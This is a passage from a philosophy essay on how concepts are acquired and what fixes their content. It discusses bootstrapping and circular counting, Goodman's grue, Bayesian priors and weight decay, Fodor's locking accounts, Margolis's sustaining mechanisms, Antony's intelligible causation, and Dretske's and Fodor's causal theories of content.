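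There is also some evidence against the model. Das, Cheyette and colleagues point out in *One is a dot, two is a pair, three is a trend* that it predicts no benefit from extra practice with small numbers for a child who already knows "one" to "three", but in training experiments such practice made the jump come earlier. They therefore put Carey's analogy back into their own model. Once a child knows three number words, two steps along the list line up with two additions of an object, and storing one rule takes less memory than storing three separate meanings.

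### Counting in a circle

In *Giving the boot to the bootstrap*, Rips, Asmuth and Bloomfield (2006) argue that bootstrapping can't give children the concept of natural numbers. They imagine three-year-old twins, Fran and Jan, who can recite the numbers up to "nine" and know what "one", "two" and "three" mean. Both infer that the next word in the list always means one more. Fran goes on to learn the usual list, but a "diabolic parent" teaches Jan a list that starts again after "nine". Jan says "none" when there are ten cookies on a plate and "one" when there are eleven.

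Jan follows the rule, moving to the next word whenever someone adds a cookie. But she uses "one" for 1, 11, 21 and so on, so her ten words don't work like the natural numbers. Rips and colleagues conclude that the rule gives the right result only if the child already knows how the list continues. The child could learn that the list never circles back, but they argue that the principles needed to learn this would make the bootstrapping rule unnecessary.

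This may be less far-fetched than it sounds. Piantadosi and colleagues quote an interview with a child who thought the numbers stop at "million and ninety-nine" and then go back to zero. When the interviewer suggested a million one hundred, the child wished there were such a number but was sure there wasn't.

One reply is that the twins begin with more than the objection allows. Margolis and Laurence (2008), in *How to learn the natural numbers*, point out that Rips and colleagues describe "two" as referring to *a* property of collections of two things, but such collections also have the property of containing two or twelve things. If a child starts with the concept TWO, and not with TWO OR TWELVE, then "two" can't apply to twelve cookies and Jan's system is ruled out. Rips and colleagues might answer that the child's behaviour doesn't show which concept the child has. But the behaviour of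 someone who has never been to Australia also doesn't show whether their concept CAT applies only to cats, or to Australian chickens as well as to cats elsewhere. Margolis and Laurence think this is scepticism about meaning in general, not a special problem with numbers. Their own account still requires children to start with quite a lot, and they suggest a partly innate number module.

Piantadosi and colleagues instead let their learner consider circular systems, such as one that returns to "one" after "five". The program for this system is longer than the ordinary counting program, and it gives the wrong words for larger sets. But when they labelled the data to fit the circular system, so that six things were "one", the model learned it. The natural numbers were therefore no more built in than the circular ones.

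However, Piantadosi and colleagues didn't include an operation for finding remainders, which would make circular systems much easier to express. They admit that if young children could easily find remainders, they would have to include the operation, and the predictions would change substantially. They also assumed that the list of words itself doesn't loop. One critic said in an anonymous review that their own objection was about a looping list. Piantadosi and colleagues answer that a learner who has found a new word at each of fifty steps should expect another at the fifty-first. That is sensible, but it is another induction, and it works only if the learner finds a list without a loop more plausible.

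### Green and grue

Rips and colleagues argue that their objection isn't just the familiar problem about induction, because the twins don't yet have two lists to choose between. That problem comes from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who invented the word "grue" in 1955. A thing is grue if it is green and someone examines it before some chosen future date, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. But if all emeralds are grue, the ones that people first examine after the date will be blue.

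To compare the two hypotheses, we can divide one posterior by the other:

P(green | *X*) / P(grue | *X*) = [P(*X* | green) / P(*X* | grue)] × [P(green) / P(grue)].

Both hypotheses predict the emeralds seen so far equally well, so the first ratio on the right is 1. That leaves the ratio of the priors, which a million more green emeralds before the date won't change. Anyone who is confident that the next century's emeralds will be green must have favoured that hypothesis from the start.

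Xu and Tenenbaum mention a similar meaning for "dog", which covers dogs first seen before next Monday and cats first seen later. Their learner gives it a prior of zero. They also explain why a learner can't avoid preferences of this kind. If every possible set of things had the same prior, the best hypothesis after three different Dalmatians would be the set of just those three, with a likelihood of 1/27, compared with 1/1,000 for the set of all ten Dalmatians in the toy world. The learner would then never extend a word to anything new.

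Goodman pointed out that whether "grue" is more complicated than "green" depends on which words we begin with, so complexity alone doesn't justify giving "grue" a lower prior. Let "bleen" mean blue if first examined before the date and green otherwise. If "grue" and "bleen" are the basic words, "green" has to be defined using the date, as grue if first examined before it and bleen otherwise.

Piantadosi and colleagues' preference for short programs has the same weakness, since circular counting needs a long program only because of the operations they chose. Some philosophers answer that green is objectively a more natural property than grue. Even if they are right, we still need to explain why people's priors favour natural properties.

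### Whether priors explain the match

Like any account on which learners test hypotheses, the Bayesian one explains why seeing doorknobs leads a child to learn DOORKNOB rather than GIRAFFE. But doorknobs seen before Monday fit DOORKNOB-UNTIL-MONDAY equally well, so the child must also start with a higher prior for DOORKNOB. Our concepts therefore fit the world partly because we were already disposed to favour concepts that fit it. The Bayesian account takes this disposition for granted, and so assumes part of the fit that it was supposed to explain.

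Fodor objected that learners can test only the hypotheses they already have. The psychologist Amy Perfors has called this objection "true but trivial". The blog post *Nativism, Rationalism and Empiricism-1* (2014) agrees that it is close to a tautology, but argues that researchers still overlook what follows from it.

Perhaps less follows from this than Fodor thought. A learner needs a hypothesis space, the range of hypotheses it can consider, but it doesn't need to have each hypothesis already formed. Piantadosi and colleagues' model did not contain the counting program until the search put it together. Niyogi (2005), in *The Universal Theory Model of Concepts and the Dissolution of the Puzzle*, distinguishes all the concepts that humans could ever reach from those that a particular person can consider now. The first set may be fixed while the second grows.

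Niyogi's experiment shows how a hypothesis space might grow. Ten adults moved 29 blocks around on a computer screen and tried to work out why some blocks lit up others. They also saw sentences with three invented verbs, "gorp", "pilk" and "seb", each of which described a different kind of interaction. Seven of the adults didn't realize that there were different kinds of blocks, and they took all three verbs to mean roughly the same thing. Niyogi then gave these seven a simpler task, from which they learned that blocks can come in two kinds. When they repeated the original experiment, all seven sorted the blocks into their kinds and chose the right verbs well above chance. They could now consider hypotheses that hadn't occurred to them the first time. The study was tiny and tested adults rather than infants, but it makes the idea of a growing hypothesis space easier to believe.

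Priors can change with experience too, as the adults' preference for names like "dog" suggests. But a learner can't acquire all of its priors from evidence, because it needs some prior to interpret the first evidence. Models don't usually show what that starting point is. Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and Goodman (2016) acknowledge in *The Logical Primitives of Thought* that modellers typically assume a model's basic components in advance.

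In *The Building Blocks of Thought* (2024), Laurence and Margolis argue that everyone has to accept some unlearned psychological starting point, and that the disagreement is about how rich it is. They reject Fodor's old view that nearly all word-sized concepts are innate, but they also think general-purpose learning mechanisms aren't enough. They think people have many innate concepts, as well as innate mechanisms specialized for learning about particular subjects.

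It won't be easy to settle what is on the list. In *Innateness*, Gross and Rey discuss the proposal that a trait is innate if it would appear in every environment within some relevant range. But in any such environment, people would presumably come to believe that they have noses, and they learn this. So even if every child preferred DOORKNOB to DOORKNOB-UNTIL-MONDAY, that wouldn't prove that the preference was innate.

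### Priors in neural networks

Many different sets of weights can make a neural network fit the same photographs. The network's design, its starting weights and the procedure for updating them together determine which set training reaches. In this way they function as a prior, although the network doesn't begin with a list of hypotheses and a probability for each.

In one common technique, weight decay, the connection is exact. Engineers add a penalty to the loss, equal to a constant λ times the sum of the squared weights. The ordinary loss for a photograph of a doorknob, −ln(*p*), is already minus the logarithm of a likelihood, namely the network's probability for the correct label. Since

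−ln(likelihood × prior) = −ln(likelihood) − ln(prior),

adding the penalty has the same effect as using a prior proportional to e^(−λ × sum of squared weights). Minimizing the new loss means looking for the weights with the highest posterior probability, on a prior that makes large weights improbable.

The unit described earlier receives an activation of 2 for a round outline and 1 for metallic shine. Suppose it needs a weighted sum of 5 to classify an object confidently as a doorknob. For a round, shiny doorknob, weights of 2 and 1, 2.5 and 0, or 0 and 5 all give that sum. The squared weights add up to 5, 6.25 and 25, so the penalty is smallest for the first pair. With those weights, a round object without shine gets a sum of 4, and a shiny object that isn't round gets only 1. The unit relies more on roundness because of the penalty and how strongly the earlier layers happened to respond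 to each feature, although the photographs gave no reason for this preference. The engineer may not know about it.

Researchers can also give a network a prior on purpose. McCoy and Griffiths (2025), in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, started with a Bayesian model that made some patterns of symbols more probable than others. They drew many artificial languages from it and had a network practise learning them, adjusting its starting weights so that it could learn a new language of this sort from a few examples. The starting weights then encoded the prior without containing a list of hypotheses. The network could learn formal patterns from little data, as a Bayesian model can, and aspects of English grammar from ordinary sentences. We know why some patterns are easier for this network to learn than others, because McCoy and Griffiths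 chose the model that produced its practice languages.

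## Acquiring a concept without inference

Even a Bayesian learner starts with priors that it didn't get from evidence. On a causal account of acquisition, people may also acquire ordinary concepts without evidence. Seeing a doorknob causes a learner to acquire the concept DOORKNOB, but it doesn't give the learner a reason for anything, just as pepper causes sneezing without being a reason to sneeze.

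Fodor called processes that produce a concept without inference brute-causal. The term covers surgery and blows to the head, where the kind of cause has no connection to the kind of concept that results. It also covers triggering, in which a particular sort of experience regularly produces a particular concept. The idea of triggering began as part of Fodor's theory that most concepts expressed by single words are innate. As Margolis describes this theory, both the concept and its trigger are innately specified.

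Cowie says in *Mad Dog Nativism* that Fodor retracted his radical nativism in his 1998 book. But whether or not the concept DOORKNOB was there beforehand, the matching problem remains, because we still need to know why the experience that produces it is an experience of doorknobs.

### Goslings and doorknobs

Evolution can sometimes explain why an animal's response suits the thing that triggers it. Goslings usually imprint on their mother, but sometimes on a person who is there when they hatch. Goslings that followed a large moving thing were more likely to survive than those that followed nothing, so the response spread. Natural selection explains why the sight of a mother goose triggers behaviour that suits a mother goose, even though the gosling makes no inference.

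Natural selection cannot have tied the concept DOORKNOB to doorknobs. That would have required a long period in which people who acquired DOORKNOB from doorknobs left more children than people who acquired it from pickles. Doorknobs are too recent for that, and it is hard to see why acquiring the concept from pickles would have made people less likely to survive. If human brains did contain DOORKNOB in advance, its connection to doorknobs would be pure luck. The same is true of CARBURETOR and PROTON. Selection is a more plausible explanation for a concept such as FOOD, but a causal account of acquisition has to cover the others as well.

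### The 1998 solution

Fodor's 1998 answer doesn't rely on evolution or on the learner's reasoning. In a passage that Margolis and Laurence quote, he allows that there must be some account of what it takes to acquire DOORKNOB, but says that "intentional vocabulary isn't required to tell it". He means that the account belongs to brain science and doesn't describe what any of the learner's states represent. Fodor says that a concept "locks" to a property when it enters the lawful relation that makes the property its content. He then has to explain why meeting doorknobs locks a concept to the property of being a doorknob.

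Doorknobs come in brass, glass and plastic, and in several shapes, so it is difficult to name a physical feature that they all share. Fodor proposed that they share an effect on us. Being a doorknob is the property that minds like ours lock to after encountering typical doorknobs. Being funny is a similar property. A joke is funny, roughly, if it tends to amuse people like us, so there is no puzzle about why funny jokes, rather than other things, amuse people.

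Margolis and Laurence think this is much too easy. They say we could use the same method to explain why children who hear English learn English, rather than Italian or the violin. We would only have to declare that an English sentence is the kind of thing that makes minds like ours jump to understanding English. Nobody would accept this as a theory of how children learn a language.

Fodor's formula does not explain why our minds tend to lock to a property that the objects in front of us have in common. If some creatures always acquired a concept that applied to giraffes from meeting typical doorknobs, the property their minds locked to after meeting typical doorknobs would be being a giraffe. The formula therefore picks out the right property only for minds that, like ours, tend to lock to something the objects in front of them share.

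The qualification "minds like ours" therefore matters a good deal. Keil and Wilson imagine someone whose abnormal colour vision makes red things seem blue. This person might see red things all day and acquire some concept other than RED. What people get from an experience depends on how they process it, and a definition of the property doesn't describe that processing.

Water is a harder case for Fodor than doorknobs. It existed long before there were any minds, and its nature has nothing to do with how it strikes us, whereas there may be no doorknobs without minds. Philosophers call things like water natural kinds. If being water is a matter of chemical structure, we can't explain why people acquire the concept WATER from water by saying that water is, by definition, whatever gives people that concept.

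Keil and Wilson report that Fodor claims, in a later chapter, that very few people in history have had natural kind concepts. This might make natural kinds less of a problem for his account. Most people's concept of water may pick out whatever strikes us as watery, and so work like DOORKNOB, while only people who know some chemistry have a concept of the natural kind. But Keil and Wilson object that Fodor himself requires concepts to be widely shared. Fodor also suggests that nobody can have the concept NATURAL KIND without having others, such as HIDDEN MICROSTRUCTURE. They point out that NATURAL KIND would then depend on its relations to other concepts, which Fodor denies of concepts in general. And if chemists get their concept of water through chemical theory, the match in their case depends more on what they have learned than on what sort of property being water is.

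### The 2008 solution

In *LOT 2*, Fodor kept the 1998 proposal but added a psychological stage. Antony sets out the new account in two steps:

1. Experience leads the learner to form a stereotype.
2. The stereotype leads to locking, and the learner now has the concept.

A stereotype is a stored summary, much like a prototype. The doorknob stereotype might include being round, hard, and about waist-high on a door. Fodor accepts that people learn stereotypes by induction. But he insists that a stereotype isn't a concept, and that the step from one to the other involves no inference and is "a kind of thing that our sort of brain tissue just does".

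This account handles the matching problem better, because the learner builds a doorknob stereotype from the statistics of doorknobs rather than giraffes. It also explains why acquiring a concept looks so much like learning, since the learner does learn the stereotype along the way. It doesn't explain why the brain goes from the doorknob stereotype to DOORKNOB rather than to some other concept.

Margolis and Laurence argue that Fodor can't assume the first step, learning a stereotype. His argument against learning concepts would apply to stereotypes too, since a learner would need the stereotype to frame a hypothesis about it. If Fodor replies that people learn stereotypes in some other way, his critics can say that people learn concepts that way too. Antony worries instead that collecting statistics about round things requires states that already represent roundness, and that getting from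 light hitting the eye to such a state raises the matching problem again.

The second step has its own difficulties. Many people have the same stereotype for gerbils and hamsters, that of a small, furry animal that lives in a cage. Margolis and Laurence point out that such people can acquire GERBIL without HAMSTER, or acquire both. I think this is their best objection, because if a brain process starts from the stereotype alone, the same stereotype should always lead to the same concept.

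Their example of colour is similar. People in different cultures largely agree about which shades are the best examples of a colour, but they draw the boundaries between colours in different places, and children learn the local boundaries as they learn the language. If biology alone determined the concept once a child had the stereotype, children everywhere should have the same colour concepts. Fodor might answer that a stereotype includes more than the best examples, so children who hear different words for borderline shades have different stereotypes. That seems possible for colours, but it doesn't work for gerbils and hamsters, because some people know nothing about gerbils that they don't also believe about hamsters.

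Other concepts lack a useful stereotype. Few people can picture a typical sample of argon or acetylcholine before they acquire the concept, and nobody acquires PURGATORY by observing purgatory. Experience with instances isn't enough either. Everyone has seen rocks fall, but Margolis and Laurence note that people who have never been exposed to Newton's physics, or what came after it, aren't in a position to acquire his concept of gravity. Medieval Europeans fell ill much as modern ones do, but thought about illness in terms of bodily fluids called humours. Surfers have concepts for many types of wave, while other people at the same beach have only a few. Which concepts people acquire depends on their interests and on what others tell them, and it is hard to see how a process could respond to what someone has said without using states that represent things.

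Fodor answered demands for more psychology by saying that "sooner or later neurology has to take over". He is right, since every psychological explanation ends somewhere, but his ends at the step that is supposed to match the concept to the right property.

### What keeps a concept attached to its property

Margolis adopts Fodor's causal theory of content as a working assumption and compares a concept to a file. On the usual theories, the file has the label "cat" because of its contents, such as notes about fur and whiskers. On Fodor's theory, the label depends on how the file is connected to cats, so two people can file very different notes under the same label. But something has to maintain the connection, usually the notes. Margolis calls whatever maintains it a sustaining mechanism, and he describes three kinds.

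- **Theory.** A physicist can tell from the results of a carefully designed experiment that a proton is present. Her knowledge of physics connects her PROTON to protons.
- **Deference.** The philosopher Hilary Putnam admitted that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech. He could still think about elms, because he knew that they are called "elms" and could rely on people who can recognize them. Fodor compares this to using litmus paper. Someone who finds out whether a liquid is an acid by dipping paper into it can tell acids from bases, and someone who asks a botanist can tell elms from beeches.
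- **Syndrome.** Most people know what cats look like, how they move and what noises they make. Margolis calls this collection of signs the cat syndrome. People also believe that cats have some hidden nature that causes the signs. If a skunk has been made up to look like a cat, they may think CAT at first, but they will take it back when they find out what is underneath.

None of these bodies of knowledge defines the concept. A person could lose one and still have the concept, as long as another connects it to the right property.

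The child who learned ZEBRA from zebras was building a syndrome-based mechanism, and Margolis explains BEE in the same way. He adds that children may take bees' ability to move by themselves as a sign that they belong to a natural kind. The information the child recorded from the first bees makes the new symbol respond to later ones, so it is no coincidence that the concept applies to the kind of thing it was learned from.

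Margolis supports this with research on how children learn words. In a 1984 study by Ellen Markman and Jean Hutchinson, two- and three-year-olds saw sets of three pictures, such as a tennis shoe, a high-heeled shoe and a foot. When the experimenter pointed to the tennis shoe and asked for another one that was the same, the children chose a thing of the same kind no more often than chance. When the experimenter called it a "dax" and asked for another dax, they did so 83% of the time. This suggests that children expect a new noun to name a kind of thing, but it doesn't show how they know which things are of the same kind. Following the psychologist Barbara Landau, Margolis suggests that they rely on shape at first and add other clues as they grow up. He admits that the evidence can be interpreted in other ways.

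Margolis's account has two gaps. The better-known one comes from Putnam's story of Twin Earth, a planet where a liquid with a different chemical make-up, XYZ, looks and behaves just like water. Most philosophers think that our concept WATER doesn't apply to XYZ. But a child who knows only how water looks, and believes that it has *some* hidden nature, would respond to XYZ just as they respond to water. Margolis says he isn't sure what to do about such cases and puts them aside.

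Margolis's account also leaves out doorknobs, because he restricts it to natural kinds, and doorknobs have no hidden nature that causes them to look like doorknobs. He says that nobody knows what leads children to look for a hidden nature in animals but not in bottles. Margolis and Laurence believe that similar accounts will work for other sorts of concept, though they don't give one for artefacts in *Learning Matters*. Such an account could easily begin with a child recording what doorknobs look like and what people do with them, and letting adults settle the doubtful cases. But a child can recognize fake bees as fakes because she believes that bees have a hidden nature, so the account would need another way to explain how she recognizes a fake doorknob.

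### Whether this is learning

Fodor denied that this amounts to *learning* the concept. In addition to the example of the ancient Greeks, who had a false theory of the stars, he imagined being dropped on his head and coming to believe that the planets go round the earth. That belief might connect him to planets and so give him PLANET, even though he hadn't learned anything.

Margolis and Laurence don't think that such flukes tell us much about ordinary cases. They don't define learning, and they think Fodor can't reasonably demand a definition, since he spent much of his career arguing that hardly any word has one. Instead they list three features of typical learning. It is a change in the mind that comes from dealing with the environment, the system that changes has the function of changing in that way, and the content of what the person acquires is related to what they experienced. Getting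 ZEBRA from encounters with zebras has all three features, while getting it from a bump on the head has only the first.

If they are right, Fodor was wrong to claim in 1975 that learning can never increase what a mind can express, because ZEBRA isn't a combination of concepts the child already had.

Fodor also asked why someone learns one concept and not another that applies to exactly the same things. Connections to the world don't seem to settle this. Whatever has a heart also has kidneys, for example, so the concepts of having a heart and having kidneys apply to the same creatures. Margolis and Laurence reply that two such concepts can differ in the mental symbols involved or in the inferences people make with them. This explains how the concepts can differ, but not why a child looking at round, shiny doorknobs forms one and not the other. To explain that, we would have to know which features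 the child records and what the child expects of them.

### The tree-ring counter

Antony agrees with Fodor that getting a concept from experience isn't a rational process, but she denies that it is therefore brute-causal. She thinks there is a third category, which she calls intelligible causation.

For Antony, a process is rational because each physical stage corresponds to a step in a good inference, and because the process responds to the physical features that stand for the logical ones. It need not contain a statement of the rule it follows. A chess player who reasons that she has moved her king, and so may not castle, is following a rule of logic that appears nowhere in her reasoning. A simple electronic circuit that combines two signals into an "and" can meet both conditions. A bump on the head that happens to produce BUMP can't, whatever meanings we assign to its stages.

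Then she describes a machine that fails the test but doesn't work by luck. A tiny cart rolls across a tree stump towards the centre, carrying a thermometer sensitive enough to detect the slight difference in temperature between the light and dark rings. A register clicks once for every two boundaries the cart crosses. A tree adds one light and one dark ring a year, so for a 40-year-old tree the cart crosses about 80 boundaries and the register ends at about 40.

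The machine has no premises and draws no conclusions. It does count, but Antony argues that counting isn't inferring, because seven doesn't follow logically from six. Still, the result is very different from a register jumping to 40 because someone kicked the cart. The rings carry information about the tree's age because a certain number of rings makes a certain age very probable, and the machine responds to the physical pattern that carries this information.

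For Antony, a causal process is intelligible if it meets two conditions:

1. The input carries information that, if someone put it into words, would be good evidence for what the output represents.
2. The process works by exploiting the physical features of the input that carry this information.

She thinks concepts normally arise in this way. A doorknob produces a perceptual state that carries the information that a thing of a certain kind is present, and the state's physical features then cause the brain to form a concept of that kind. Both of Fodor's steps in *LOT 2* might be processes like this. The account also distinguishes her two toddlers who have the concept BUMP, since only the first forms it through a process that exploits information from the bump.

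This seems to me a better description of the ordinary case than either of Fodor's options, and it isn't limited to natural kinds. It is less clear that it explains the match. The same perceptual state carries information about doorknobs, round shiny things and metal. Antony requires only that the output fit *part* of the information in the input, so a child who forms ROUND SHINY THING has a concept just as intelligible as DOORKNOB. Her conditions rule out GIRAFFE, but not concepts of other properties that doorknobs typically have.

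The tree-ring counter exists because people built it to count rings, and the number on its register is about years only because they read it that way. Antony warns that we shouldn't conclude that intelligible causation needs a designer. She says such processes "can—and do—arise naturally", but she doesn't say how.

If a storm had blown the cart together out of scrap, it would still respond to the rings of every stump. We could explain why it clicked 40 times on this one by describing the thermometer and the register, without mentioning the storm. So Antony can explain each particular match without design or selection. But the machine's existence would be an enormous coincidence. If human brains contain processes that turn perceptual information about many thousands of kinds of thing into concepts of those kinds, luck isn't a serious explanation of why they exist, and natural selection is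 the obvious alternative.

This also removes the difficulty that doorknobs are too recent for selection to have prepared anyone for them. Selection only had to favour people who could form concepts of whatever they kept running into, and their descendants could then use the same ability on doorknobs. Several philosophers have suggested similar accounts. Horsey (2006), in *The Content and Acquisition of Lexical Concepts*, borrows the idea of a "learning instinct" from the study of animal behaviour and argues that people develop perceptual detectors for the objects they meet, which requires innate mechanisms but not innate concepts. Margolis and Laurence find it plausible that our habit of looking for hidden natures is an adaptation for dealing with natural kinds.

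### Whether usefulness can explain origin

*Spencerism and the Causal Theory of Reference* rejects much of this approach. The paper argues that how a concept came to exist and what we use it for don't explain each other. It admits that this sounds wrong, since it is natural to ask what could explain why we have a concept of doorknobs, if not doorknobs and our dealings with them.

The argument comes from evolutionary biology. Some giraffes happened to have longer necks, for reasons unrelated to any need to reach high leaves, and they left more offspring. A trait's usefulness explains why it spread but not why it first appeared. Its origin doesn't settle its use either, since bones that reptiles use for biting turned into bones that mammals use for hearing. The paper contrasts this with the nineteenth-century philosopher Herbert Spencer's view that the environment moulds the mind in its own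 image, and follows the psychologist William James instead. James held that new ideas start as accidental products of an unstable brain, and that the environment then keeps some and destroys others.

The paper's most helpful example is the immune system. Biologists used to think that the body must somehow learn from an invading substance how to make an antibody that fits it, because there are too many possible invaders to prepare for. They now think that an invader can stimulate an animal to make a particular antibody only if the animal was already making some of it. The antibody fits the invader very well, although neither shaped the other. If concepts are like antibodies, a doorknob selects DOORKNOB from the structures already in the brain rather than creating it.

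I think this is right about where mutations come from, but it doesn't show much about learning. An antibody multiplies because it physically sticks to the invader. Similarly, for a doorknob to select the right structure in the brain, that structure must respond to some feature of doorknobs, which looks like a case of Antony's intelligible causation. Not every change in an individual has to start at random, either. In gradient descent, the error on each photograph determines the direction the weights move. So some of the resulting structure comes from the photographs, though only because the network was already built to change that way. According to the paper itself, an organism can't gain new structure from its environment unless it already has suitable structures, and Margolis and Antony could both accept that.

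The disagreement is partly about the word "concept". In the paper, a concept is an internal structure that makes it possible to refer to certain things, whatever its owner uses it for. For example, the mechanism of a vending machine built in Germany to detect euros determines which objects will set it off, including Greek euros and well-made toy ones. The machine's location determines which of these objects people put in it. On this view, someone could have the concept of water in a world without water, just as an animal that lives in a dark cave could have eyes.

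If we look only at the mechanism, the machine never makes a mistake, because toy euros set it off just as real ones do. The paper says the same about frogs, whose brains respond identically to flies and to inedible imitations. It accepts that the frog's history gives *us* a reason to distinguish the two cases, but says that this doesn't give the frog two different internal structures. That may well be true, but it leaves out the difference between catching a fly and being fooled by an imitation.

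## Causal theories of what a concept represents

Causal theories of content try to use causes, laws and probabilities to explain why a frog that snaps at an imitation fly has made a mistake. They can't assume that the frog's brain state already means *fly*, because they are supposed to explain that meaning.

The American philosopher Fred Dretske began with instruments. A fuel gauge carries information about the tank whether or not anyone looks at it. Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, repeats a definition from his 1981 book. A signal *r* carries the information that *s* is *F* if and only if

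P(*s* is *F* | *r*, *k*) = 1,

and the probability is less than 1 given *k* alone. Here *k* is whatever the receiver already knows. So the gauge carries the information that there is fuel in the tank if its reading leaves no chance that the tank is empty, and the driver didn't already know this.

Dretske defends the strict requirement of a probability of 1 by arguing that any lower threshold causes problems. Suppose 0.9 were enough. A signal could then carry the information that something is red and the information that it is square, each with a probability of 0.91, but not the information that it is a red square, because the probability of both together might be only 0.83. Information could also be lost along a chain. A sound might carry the information that the doorbell rang, and the ringing might carry the information that someone pressed the button, but the sound might not carry the information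 that someone pressed the button. The information also wouldn't amount to knowledge. If 94 of the 100 balls in a bag are red, someone who draws a ball without looking doesn't know that it is red.

Dretske doesn't require a signal to rule out every conceivable mishap. The spring in a voltmeter could suddenly go soft, but engineers ignore that possibility when they work out what a reading indicates, and Dretske does the same.

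Information in this sense differs from the content of a concept in two ways. First, information can't be false, whereas people can apply a concept wrongly. A gauge that reads half full when the tank is empty doesn't carry the information that there is fuel in the tank. Second, one signal carries many pieces of information at once, whereas a concept has a particular content. A signal that carries the information that something is square also carries the information that it is a rectangle and that it isn't a circle.

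### Horses, and cows at dusk

Suppose that a child has a brain state that we can call a detector. On any given occasion there is a 0.01 probability that a horse is present, and horses fire the detector 90% of the time. There is a 0.20 probability that a cow is present at dusk, when cows look enough like horses to fire the detector 10% of the time. The two never turn up together, and nothing else fires it. Then

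P(firing) = (0.01 × 0.90) + (0.20 × 0.10) = 0.009 + 0.020 = 0.029.

| | Horse | Cow at dusk | Either one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that it is present | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Probability of a firing when it is present | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.138 |
| Share of all firings | 31% | 69% | 100% |
| Increase in the chance of a firing | 31-fold | 3.4-fold | 4.8-fold |

The increases compare the second row with 0.029, the chance of a firing when we don't know what is present.

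By Dretske's definition, a firing carries the information that there is a horse or a cow at dusk, but not that there is a horse, because the probability of a horse is only 0.31. If the content of the state were the information it carries, the state would mean *horse or cow at dusk*. This is the disjunction problem again, which Fodor (1984) put in its best-known form. A lower threshold wouldn't solve it, since "horse or cow" is always at least as probable as "horse". If we instead picked the single kind of animal that causes the most firings, the content would be *cow*.

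Covariation also doesn't determine whether a concept represents a near cause or a distant one. A horse reflects light, the light forms an image on the child's retina, and the image leads the concept to fire. The firings vary with horses only because they vary with these images, so covariation doesn't explain why the concept is about horses rather than the images. Philosophers call this the distality problem.

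Properties that always occur together remain a difficulty. Dretske can deal with some of these cases. If every sphere in the neighbourhood happens to be plastic, a state can still carry information about shape and not about plastic, because it would have responded in the same way to a glass sphere. But this works only if the properties occur together by accident. When a law connects them, a signal that carries information about one carries information about the other. We can't even imagine some pairs occurring separately. A commenter on the blog post *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?* observes that whatever causal relation we have to cows, we also have to cow stages, meaning cows at particular moments.

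### The learning period

A causal theory can exclude cows mistaken for horses at dusk by counting only what fires the detector under normal conditions, such as good light. But it must then explain why the causes that operate in daylight should decide what the state means at dusk. Even in perfect light, a horse fires the detector by producing an image on the retina, so the restriction doesn't settle whether the state represents the horse or the image.

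Dretske's own solution starts with maps. A patch of blue ink means water because mapmakers use it for that, so it still means water when a careless mapmaker puts it where there is none. Nobody assigns a use to a brain state, but Dretske thinks learning can give it one. A teacher shows a child birds and other animals and corrects the child's mistakes until some structure in the brain responds to the information that a thing is a bird. The structure then has the content *bird*. If an airplane later triggers the same structure and the child says "bird", the child has a false belief.

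Suppose the teacher shows the child horses and cows only in daylight. During these lessons every firing comes from a horse, so the probability of a horse given a firing is 1, and the content is *horse*. After the lessons, most firings come from cows at dusk, but these are errors.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Fodor made two objections to this in 1984. One is that learning has no clear end, since children go on trying out words and correcting themselves for years. The more damaging one is that a cow at dusk could have set off the detector even on the last day of the lessons, had the teacher shown one, so the lessons didn't produce a detector that responds only to horses. Replying that the teacher *meant* the child to learn about horses relies on the content of the teacher's thoughts, which a causal theory also has to explain.

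Dretske could reply that only the examples in the lessons count, not the ones that might have been there, but his treatment of water makes this difficult. All the water that a child learns from contains oxygen atoms, so he has to explain why the child's concept doesn't mean *oxygen*. He answers that rust and air also contain oxygen, and a child who had learned WATER wouldn't respond to them as water. He thus uses the child's responses to new samples to rule out oxygen. But if we test the horse detector on new samples, cows at dusk will sometimes trigger it. He would need a reason to count the child's response to rust but not the detector's response to cows.

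### Asymmetric dependence

In 1987 Fodor proposed a theory that doesn't divide a life into lessons and what comes after. On this theory, a symbol means *horse* if it meets three conditions:

1. It is a law that horses cause the symbol.
2. Anything else that causes the symbol does so only because horses do, whereas horses would cause it even if the other things didn't.
3. This dependence holds now, and isn't just a fact about how the symbol's causes came about.

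Cows at dusk fire the child's detector because they look like horses. If horses didn't fire it, cows wouldn't either, but horses would still fire it if the child's eyesight improved and cows no longer did. So the detector's content is *horse*, even though cows cause 69% of the firings.

Margolis likes Fodor's theory because it doesn't treat error as a special problem. Thinking about fur may reliably make someone think about cats, but this isn't a mistake, and CAT doesn't mean *cat or thought about fur*. Likewise, the question "What kind of animal is named Fido?" makes people think DOG, but presumably only because DOG is already connected with dogs. The theory can even allow for UNICORN, since there could be a law about what unicorns would cause even if none exist.

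The third condition excludes cases like Pavlov's dogs. The bell made the dogs salivate only because food had done so first, but salivating doesn't mean *food*.

One objection is that an electrode placed carefully in the brain could fire the detector even if horses didn't, so not every cause of its firing depends on horses. Another concerns jadeite and nephrite, two minerals that people couldn't tell apart and called "jade". Anyone who stopped responding to one would also stop responding to the other, so the dependence runs both ways and the theory assigns neither mineral as the content. It doesn't assign *jade* either, because the connection with jade and the connections with the two minerals also depend on each other.

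Mariano, in *Double Disjunctivitis*, adds that one property can be lawfully connected to several symbols. A horse, for instance, may set off both HORSE and ANIMAL. We therefore need to know why a symbol has one property as its content and why that property isn't also the content of other symbols.

The hardest thing to explain is why a cow's power to excite certain neurons should depend on a horse's. The natural explanation, that the neurons mean *horse* and the child mistakes the cow for one, is circular, because Fodor uses the dependence to explain what the neurons mean.

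We could try to explain the dependence without mentioning meaning by saying that horses and cows at dusk produce similar images, and the detector responds to these images. But then the theory seems to make the images the content, since horses fire the detector only by producing them. It also becomes doubtful that the cows' effect on the detector depends on the horses' effect. If someone painted every horse bright orange, horses might stop firing the detector, but cows at dusk would still fire it. Fodor gets the dependence he wants if we imagine changing the detector, but not if we imagine changing the horses. He needs a reason to consider only changes to the detector, and that reason can't rely on what the detector means.

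Margolis's sustaining mechanisms partly answer this objection. A person who believes that horses have a hidden nature will stop thinking HORSE when better light shows that the animal is a cow, and will come to accept that the orange horses are horses. Asymmetric dependence is therefore more plausible for the concepts of someone who can correct their mistakes than for a detector working on its own.

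### The first cause

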